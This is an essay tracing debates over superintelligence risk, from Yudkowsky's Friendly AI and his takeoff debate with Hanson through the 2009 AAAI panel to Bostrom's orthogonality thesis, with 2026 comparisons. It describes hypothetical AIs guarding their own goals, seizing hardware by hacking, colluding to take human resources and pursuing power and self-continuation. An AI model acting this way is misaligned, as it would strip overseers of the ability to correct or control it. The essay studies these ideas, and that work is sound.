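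Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he credits a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen without any mind choosing them. Comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", which steers the future into a small set of possible outcomes. A planning machine of this kind needs a model of what its actions lead to and a rule for ranking the results. The same model can serve any ranking, so a powerful machine could steer toward anything. Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

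In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls once arguing that the need for speed justified some risk of a fundamental mistake. He later saw that the mistake would have been fatal, and he decided to write no code for an AI until he knew that it was safe, though he expected to lose standing among AI developers by saying so.

This account comes from Yudkowsky's memory six years later, which he admits others have had to correct, but the reasoning can be judged without it. Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in a comment below the essay that someone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. Legg also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved safety before building would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building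 powerful AI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Both arguments are sound, which makes the problem hard, because a careful developer can't protect anyone by stopping alone.

### Friendly AI and the case for starting early

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper setting out the institute's position, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) defined Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that remain stable while it improves itself. Good behavior today is not enough, because an AI might rewrite itself many times and its motivations could change.

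The paper mentions a million successive changes to the code, none of which can be allowed to have catastrophic effects. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per change would have to be under about one in 100 million. Ordinary testing could hardly show that the risk was so low, so the institute wanted something closer to mathematical proof.

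The institute had a reason to think stable goals were possible. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses it. In the same way, an AI that can foresee the results of changing itself should usually protect the goals it already has. This makes the starting goals very important, since a machine with bad ones would protect those too. Yudkowsky and his co-authors therefore wanted an AI that preferred to be Friendly, and rejected adding a "conscience module" to restrain one that wanted to do harm.

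They also thought it would be a mistake to give an AI a fixed list of values, because an AI with the official morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI could learn what people value by observing and questioning them, and perhaps aim at what people would ask for if they knew more and had thought longer.

There was a case for starting safety work before anyone knew how to build such a machine. The authors admitted that they could not be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades, but they could not rule it out either. Past failures did not prove that AI would never succeed, and researchers in 2010 had faster hardware, larger datasets and better learning algorithms than their predecessors. Not knowing the date is a poor reason to wait if the preparation is slow. If the safety work takes thirty years and people start it twenty years before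 the machines arrive, they will finish ten years too late.

The paper concedes that ways to reduce the risk will become easier to study as advanced AI gets closer. Early work is therefore worth doing mainly if later researchers can build on it. The paper proposes theoretical work on self-modifying AI, models of how AI might develop, research on emulating human brains, and better institutions, including ways to avoid an arms race that the least cautious competitor might win.

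These proposals have had mixed success. One of the paper's examples was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Developers do not build the leading models of 2026 that way. The suggestion that machines learn values from people was closer, because developers now train models on human examples and judgements. The worry about an arms race has become more pressing.

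Ben Goertzel, an AI developer and the institute's former director of research, accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that he had not found a clear logical argument for the institute's much stronger fears anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Anyone who wanted such an argument had to assemble it from scattered pieces. As a criticism of the writing, this was fair, and a ten-page paper that summarises its conclusions and refers readers elsewhere did not answer it.

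### Yudkowsky's case for a fast and local takeoff

Yudkowsky made his longest case for a sudden takeoff in late 2008, on the blog he shared with Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky called an AI's sudden rise in ability "foom". He claimed that this rise would probably be fast and "local", meaning that one project would capture it. He wrote that most critics disputed the speed, but that Hanson disputed the locality.

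Human evolution was Yudkowsky's main evidence about speed. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and he thought it had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains. If improvements became much harder to find as brains got better, progress should have slowed dramatically. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Homo habilis*. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees working together can't do what one person can. Yudkowsky concluded that returns had not diminished up to the human level, and saw nothing special about that level that would make them diminish soon after.

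There is little evidence about intelligence above the human level, since no animal has evolved it. Yudkowsky took the many visible flaws in human thinking as a sign that a designer could go further. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Yudkowsky's next argument was about insights, pieces of knowledge that make a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. People have accumulated many insights, but a modern physicist still thinks with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that invented a better way to store memories could install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky expected this cycle of self-improvement either to stall or to keep accelerating. EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, had improved for a while and then stalled. He thought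 steady growth was very unlikely, because the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

Hanson found this unconvincing. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He wrote that if you choose two factors that reinforce each other and leave out everything that slows them down, you can easily get infinity from the mathematics. The long record of steady growth is a good reason to doubt that the range between stalling and exploding is as narrow as Yudkowsky thought. But the human brain stayed much the same throughout that record, and Yudkowsky's argument was about what would happen when that changed.

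Software also spreads much more easily than brains grow. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI expanding onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. The extra hardware could make slow self-improvement fast even if the AI had learned nothing new.

These arguments would apply to several AI projects at once, so Yudkowsky needed another reason to expect one of them to pull ahead. He pointed to the variety of AI designs. Two AIs that saw an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, and would in effect think in different languages. Developers in 2008 shared collections of examples, but hardly anyone bought knowledge that another program had already learned. An AI's improvements would therefore mostly stay within the project that made them.

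### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants money from an investor. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, long before most people had heard of them. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small improvements,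 which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because improving a mouse does not improve its inventor's brain. He was right about the difference, but it supports his conclusion only if a few changes to a mind can make it far more capable. Hanson suspected that the whole dispute was about whether they can. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If content matters more than architecture, projects that share content will usually beat a project that starts from scratch on its own.

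In a rough calculation, Hanson supposed that a project found twenty deep insights about architecture and that each doubled its AI's power. The AI would become about a million times as powerful. Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough" to overtake the world, because an AI that started with one person's capacity would need about 33 doublings to match the world's population, which he counted as roughly ten billion people. He had seen no evidence that so many powerful insights existed or that one team could find them quickly. Yudkowsky thought that correcting the waste in human scientific thinking would already give a factor of a thousand, and that an AI could reach advanced nanotechnology long before it matched the whole economy.

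Hanson also drew on history, in which he counted three great jumps in the growth of human capabilities, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Farmers and industrialists gained less of a lead over their rivals than the first humans had, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. He expected another jump within the next century, perhaps to a growth rate hundreds of times faster, but he expected that growth to be spread across the world economy. He thought the jump might begin with emulations, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers.

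Hanson wanted theories of the distant future to be tested first on cases that people could check. Yudkowsky asked which theories, tested before humans existed, could have predicted what humans would do. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence. His rule still protects well against invented theories, but it can fail for the kind of event they were arguing about.

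Yudkowsky replied that even if Hanson was right that no AI would leave the others behind, the AIs together might leave humans behind. He argued that machines could share improvements that no biological brain could use, and that people would be like a country in which nobody can invest. The AIs might then agree to take our resources. Hanson answered that the AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would threaten these institutions. This gives the AIs a reason for restraint, but it's uncertain how strong it would be, since human societies have often respected property among their own members while taking it from outsiders.

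### The return on reinvested thinking

The two men were arguing about how much further improvement each improvement would make possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Reinvestment here means anything an AI might do to think better, such as writing better algorithms or obtaining faster computers.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out once the source of neutrons is gone, and if k is above 1, it grows.

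The same reasoning can be applied to an AI in which each improvement leads to a further improvement k times as large. When k is below 1, an initial improvement of size 1 eventually produces a total of 1/(1 − k), which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit in this simple model.

The speed of growth also depends on the time between steps. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Over about 14 doublings, the output grew 16,000-fold. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

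An AI company has fast and slow steps too. Changing a program may take minutes, training a large model may take months, and building a chip factory takes years. If each round of self-improvement required new factories, people would have time to react even if k were well above 1. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires the fast steps to be enough on their own, at least until the AI can speed up the slow ones.

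Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1, and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, roughly as Hanson expected. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 for the fast steps alone. Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor's chain reaction would become self-sustaining, but Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood thinking well enough to make the same calculation for AI. The paper therefore provides a common measure for the dispute but does not settle it.

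### What would count against each of them

Yudkowsky listed developments that would contradict his theory. One was an AI that improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopped. Another was an AI that its programmers pushed smoothly up to and past human level without it understanding its own workings or starting an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out a large population of specialised AIs that traded skills and grew together, with no single AI better than a person overall. He thought smooth progress up to average human ability was possible, but said it would count somewhat against his theory.

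Hanson's claims imply a similar list, though he did not make one himself. It would count against him if one project pulled far ahead of rivals with similar resources, or if a few ideas about architecture produced most of the progress. He also wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He admired CYC, the hand-built store of facts, for its vast content. Yudkowsky thought CYC would be harmless on any computer, even one as big as the Moon.

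Both men tended to protect their theories from disproof. When Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's account against the speed of past growth, Yudkowsky answered that he meant the speed at which useful designs appeared, which population and output might not reflect. That may be true, but he offered no practical way to measure that speed. Hanson allowed for such a wide range of growth rates that a global takeoff lasting a few years would have fitted his view.

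### How the positions look in 2026

On concentration, the evidence so far favours Hanson, because no project has anything like the lead that Yudkowsky described. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Another Google model had taken first place as recently as late October. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

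Information has also leaked in a way he did not expect. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This works even if the two have quite different designs, so learned knowledge can pass between AIs without anyone translating their internal concepts. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason the Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors. If they and the US government stop the practice, the leaders may pull further ahead.

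Public rankings may also understate a lead. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they have released. Rivals can't distil those models without access to them. Still, two companies with strong unreleased models differ from the single runaway project debated in 2008.

Neither man foresaw what kind of AI would succeed. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks because their builders don't understand how they solve problems, and he mocked plans to build AI by adding computing power. Developers then did much of what he had mocked. Hanson's preferred routes, CYC and brain emulation, did not produce the leading systems either. But he had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training on a huge amount of human writing does almost exactly that. Yudkowsky was right that a machine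 that could do one difficult human job could also learn many others, as the breadth of the 2026 models shows.

The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. Developers have improved AI step by step for years, and it has passed average human ability at many tasks without an intelligence explosion. By Yudkowsky's own standard, that counts somewhat against his view. But he expected the explosion to begin when an AI could do AI research as well as human experts, and the models of 2026 still fail at important parts of that work. Nobody has yet observed what happens when a system can improve itself without people. It's also unknown whether rivals would keep up if one company reached that point a few months early. A few months is a small lead at today's pace, but if progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of today's progress.

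Hanson's hope that shared institutions would protect people is equally untested, because no population of AIs yet has the power to do without us.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train modern AI systems but do not design the systems' goals, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals that nobody intended. They call on governments to agree on a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky had at first wanted to build superintelligence quickly, and later to build it safely. He now wanted nobody to build it until people understood far more.

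Reviewers of the book disagreed. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found the argument clear and its conclusions hard to accept. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, thought the argument was superficially appealing but fatally flawed. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that an AI with imperfect goals would not necessarily want to take over, and that the book relies too much on a sudden jump in AI ability.

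Clara Collier made a related criticism in the magazine *Asterisk*, arguing that the book's case still needs the rapid takeoff of the 2008 debate but barely defends it. In her view, if AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems that misbehave and learn how to control stronger ones. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a rapid takeoff. However slowly AI improves, he argued, some system will be the first able to overpower humanity, and methods that worked on systems too weak to try may fail on that one.

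Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove this first test, but it does affect how well people can prepare. Practicing on a system slightly weaker than the dangerous one is much better than practicing on one a thousand times weaker. How much the practice helps depends on whether an AI behaves the same way when it could win as when it could not.

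## The AAAI panel of 2009: leading researchers weigh the warnings

In 2008, while Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about takeoff on their blog, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) began to examine the same prospect. Its president at the time, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a group of leading AI researchers called the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The panel was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of human control, and in its report it proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

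### The members and their task

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI named 25 members from many parts of the field. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on machine learning, Barbara Grosz of Harvard on language, and Sebastian Thrun on driverless cars. The panel did not include Vinge, Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who had done the most to publicise the idea of superintelligence.

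The association asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and asked the panel to respond to the concern that people could lose control of such machines. It also asked whether guidelines for researchers, or policies that constrain autonomous systems, would help. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the group on the pace of progress and on control, Milind Tambe led the group on disruptive advances, and David Waltz led the group on ethics and law.

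Horvitz explained his motives in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He felt that the field would eventually have to make a statement, because a growing number of people in technology were talking about intelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, comparing their ideas to the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

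### Why the panel met at Asilomar

After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the panel's members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new way of joining genetic material from different organisms. They had already halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and their meeting led to guidelines for continuing the work.

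Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for reflection. They also wanted to recall the social responsibility shown by the biologists who had met there, but saw no further similarity. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving technique that already worked, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

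This was a fair description of the field in 2009. Its founders' early forecasts had been wrong by decades, and no program came close to general human ability. Unlike in 1975, there was no dangerous experiment to stop, which justified less urgency but did not show that the danger would remain remote.

### What the interim report found

Horvitz and Selman published the interim report in August 2009. It contains four findings about superintelligence and control:

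- There was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.
- The group suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to direct attention to the benefits of AI and to shorter-term problems.
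- Members agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, in order to minimise unexpected outcomes.
- Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. They expected technical work to clarify how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

The third finding is close to what people worried about superintelligence were asking for. Yudkowsky's institute also wanted methods for guaranteeing a system's behavior, but it wanted the guarantees to hold even while the system rewrote itself.

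Much of the report concerns nearer-term problems, and here the panel showed good foresight. Members recommended work on privacy, on systems that can explain their reasoning, and on legal liability when an autonomous system causes harm. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software that learns about its victims. The New York Times reported that panel members asked what a criminal could do with a speech program that passed for a human. Criminals have since used cloned voices for fraud.

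Mitchell told the newspaper that he had gone to Asilomar thinking the predictions of Kurzweil and of Bill Joy, a computer scientist alarmed by intelligent machines, were far off. He said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies collect on people's lives, which is a concern about privacy rather than superintelligence.

### What the report left unargued

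The report proposes sharing the rationale for the scientists' comfort but doesn't give it. Two of its remarks could serve as reasons. The first is that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook ordinary applications. This may be true, but it has no bearing on whether those outcomes are possible. The second is that AI had progressed slowly, which is some evidence that human-level machines were not close. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen after such machines arrived, which was the subject of Good's argument.

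Hanson had raised several better objections a few months earlier in his debate with Yudkowsky, and Good himself had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. The members may well have discussed such objections, but Horvitz and Selman included none in the report.

The phrase "low likelihood" is also too vague to guide a decision. A 5% chance and a one-in-a-million chance are both low, but only the smaller one would justify turning to other problems. The report contains no probability or time frame, although the association had asked about timing. A member who expected an intelligence explosion in 2100 and one who thought it impossible could both have accepted the wording.

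It was also premature to reassure the public when some members thought the idea still needed a proper definition. It is reasonable to doubt a vague claim, because whoever makes it should make it precise. But telling the public that the outcome is unlikely is also a claim and needs support.

*AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) criticised the plan to reassure people. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. This is a better argument that such machines are possible than that they will arrive so soon. He accepted that people might keep control of the machines, but was more afraid of what the owners would do with that control. They might use robot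 armies to support dictators, or buy greater intelligence for themselves and use it to become richer still. Even if the panel was right about control, it could still have been wrong to be comfortable.

A 2012 book reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, which still described the final report as not yet issued. In a reply printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel wrote that the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, mentioned deep learning as a promising approach, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake. Vinge, in a friendlier reply, agreed with the panel about the value of better collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome.

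### McAllester's disagreement

McAllester, who led the group on control, took an intelligence explosion more seriously than the report suggests. He described his views to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who published them in July 2009. According to Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, and that this could happen within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones:

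1. **Operational sentience.** People can easily converse with computers. McAllester thought we would notice this when automated help systems became genuinely helpful.
2. **The AI chain reaction.** A computer turns itself into a better version, which does the same again.

Unlike Good, McAllester thought computers would need the chain reaction before they could do everything humans can. If he was right, the absence of human-level AI would be weak evidence that self-improvement was far away.

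Fortnow disagreed. He believed people have self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that no machine could have, so there would never be a singularity. He gave no argument for this, and several readers asked what people could do that a computer could not.

One reader tried to prove that no machine can build a more intelligent one, but noticed that the proof ignores time. The argument was that if machine A can build machine B, A can also simulate B and do whatever B does, so B cannot be more intelligent than A. But someone who does one sum a second would need more than 300 years to do ten billion, while a computer can do them in seconds. People can therefore build a machine that does things they could never do themselves, even if they understand every step.

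When a correspondent later asked whether the panel had made progress in sharing its rationale, McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording. He personally thought that nobody should dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades, and said he was trying his hardest to make it happen. Horvitz also expressed less certainty than the report did, telling an interviewer that he had "mixed feelings". The phrase "overall skepticism" probably described the majority accurately, but it left out the view of the person who had led the discussion.

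The public presentation had the same weakness. The programme of IJCAI (2009), a major international AI conference, lists eight speakers for a one-hour July session on the study, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester.

### Selman's explanation of the shift in opinion

About five years after the panel, Selman gave a talk on how opinion had changed. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that members had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. They had felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

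Selman's main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work, after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that something else would supply the facts about the world. A planning program might work out how to clear a table, but only if someone told it where the plates were. In Selman's words, even Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team built in 2005, had driven "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could connect them to decades of existing work. Selman therefore expected a much larger gain than perception alone would bring.

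The cause was deep learning. Selman noted that its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He took this as support for Moravec's view that weak hardware had held AI back. He admitted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. He also attributed the advance to large collections of human-made data, big engineering teams, and commercial interest on a scale new to the field.

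This account suggests that researchers were comfortable in 2009 largely because progress was slow. Nobody had refuted Good's argument by then, and better image recognition did not prove it five years later. The researchers had changed their estimate of how soon the question would matter. That was a good reason to pay more attention, but it had little bearing on whether self-improvement would accelerate or run into diminishing returns.

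Selman still saw important unknowns, including common sense. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A reader has to know about materials to see that "it" means the table. The leading models of 2026 usually handle such sentences easily.

Researchers still had not agreed on what to do. Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban the most dangerous ones. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but it would be much harder to restrict face recognition or autonomous driving, which also have other uses. He preferred safeguards inside AI systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or separate AI programs that monitor the main one. Nobody has yet proved useful limits of this kind for the leading models.

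### What members did next

Some members kept the discussion going inside the field. In 2013, Thrun spoke on a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at a major AI conference. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembers the 45-minute discussion as "intense but cordial". Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, also spoke, so the field was now debating the matter with some of the outsiders.

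In 2014 Horvitz founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which is meant to assess the effects of AI every five years. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included the loss of control among the topics and asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise, and what research could make it less likely. The 2009 panel had proposed to reassure people about this possibility, but Horvitz now treated the question as open. He still expected that delays in using helpful AI would do more harm than the applications people feared.

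Grosz, who chaired the study's standing committee, summarised the 2009 findings in a talk the following year. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz (2015) stressed "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control, which the interim report had mentioned only indirectly. She also listed technical surprises that might cause a jump in ability, with deep learning as her example. The interim report doesn't mention deep learning, so hindsight may have influenced her choice. She also worried that public anxiety could slow useful applications or even shut down important research.

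The study's first report came out in 2016, from a group led by Peter Stone, who had also been on the 2009 panel. GeekWire summarised it as a reason to stop worrying about a robot uprising for at least the next 15 years. This was more specific than the panel's "low likelihood" because it gave a period that people can check. That same year Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence. By then, Ng had publicly dismissed fears of it.

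In his November 2023 slides, *I. The MathZero Project II. AI Safety, AI Architectures, and AI Consciousness*, McAllester (2023) proposed making advanced AI safe by legally allowing only one kind of AGI, which he called a personal "advobot". Each advobot's fundamental goal would be to fulfil one person's expressed requests within the law. Society could restrict all advobots at once by changing the law, and because everyone would have one, no single person would gain too much power. He also wanted such systems to keep their beliefs and goals in a readable memory, where people could inspect and correct them.

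The proposal has the advantage of a simple goal, and it keeps a person responsible for what each system does. But it requires developers to give an AI a goal it will reliably pursue. McAllester recognised this was difficult with language models, because they learn to imitate people, who don't have clear objectives and don't always do as they are told. He also said the models of 2023 were not agents, meaning they didn't pursue goals through the full range of actions open to people. Three years later, companies give their models long tasks to carry out on their own, so the difficulty he described is now a practical one.

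## Bostrom's "Superintelligence", 2014: the argument that it would be dangerous

In 2009 the AAAI panel called a large-scale loss of human control unlikely but did not publish its reasons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued in detail that such a loss could happen by default. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant and put off asking how to tame it until they have found an egg. The book sold well, and in August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk made headlines by agreeing with Bostrom that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

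Bostrom did not base his case on trends. He mentions Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones, and that another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. But he puts little weight on this pattern. His main argument is a chain of claims about any superintelligence, however it comes about:

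1. A superintelligence could become powerful enough to decide what happens to humanity.
2. Its intelligence would not determine its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake.
3. Most final goals would give it reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and its own continued operation.
4. A superintelligence whose goals left out something people need would therefore be likely to take it from them.

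*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives Bostrom's conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. This is weaker than saying that catastrophe is certain, and it leaves room for designers to prevent it.

In Bostrom's best-known example, a manufacturer gives the AI that runs its factory a single final goal, which is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI later becomes superintelligent.

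### Does intelligence bring power?

Bostrom points out that gorillas are much stronger than we are, but their survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He traces our advantage to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" since our last common ancestor with the great apes. A machine that surpassed us in intelligence might gain the same kind of power over us.

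This comparison supports the argument only if more intelligence brings more power, which is part of what has to be shown. People did gain power over gorillas, but a lone person in a forest without tools has no power over them. Our power comes from knowledge that millions of people have shared over thousands of years, and still more intelligence would not necessarily add to it. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun point out that those who seek power are rarely the smartest.

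The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more practical objection in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Without human cooperation, he writes, a hostile AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". He quotes Ramez Naam, who argues that an AI that designed a faster chip for itself would still have to manufacture it, which takes factories, energy and materials from all over the world.

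Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could get cooperation by earning money, persuading people, breaking into computers, or inventing things that others want, and success at any of these would help with the rest. The paperclip maker would start with its owners' cooperation. If it cut costs every month, they would give it a larger budget and let it negotiate with suppliers. Pinker's argument depends on people withholding help from a useful machine, but companies already connect their AI systems to the internet and let them act. Naam's point still matters because building factories takes time, during which people could notice what was happening.

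The paperclip maker could ignore human wishes only if it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether any system could get that far ahead depends largely on the speed of takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated. If a hundred AIs of similar ability existed, the paperclip maker would have to bargain with them, or might lose to them. As Yudkowsky had told Hanson, having many AIs would not necessarily protect people.

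The gorilla example therefore shows only that a gap in intelligence can lead to a gap in power. The argument that it would do so again depends on what a superintelligence could do and how quickly.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom had already worked out the second and third links. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two perpendicular axes gives no information about its position on the other.

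Bostrom warns against imagining artificial minds as human ones. Old science fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that a giant insect would find women attractive. A real alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food and injury. An AI need not care about either, and could plan brilliantly while wanting only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

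The main argument for the thesis is that planning works the same way for any goal. To make more paperclips, the factory's AI has to forecast the price of steel, find bottlenecks and anticipate strikes. These skills would be just as useful for running a hospital, but having them wouldn't make the AI prefer that goal to making paperclips.

Some philosophers would object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom replies that beliefs alone may not motivate anyone, as David Hume held. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be superb at planning but unable to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache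 on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. His examples include AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI pursues whatever its reward signal measures, so changing what earns the reward changes its goal but not its intelligence.

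The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and developers build only a few of those. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that it is easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that valued only calculating the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down, since a few lines of code can define pi. But developers of modern AI instead train models on human writing and then reward good answers, and for such a model "be helpful" may be a more natural aim than "make paperclips". The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but it doesn't show that bad values are likely.

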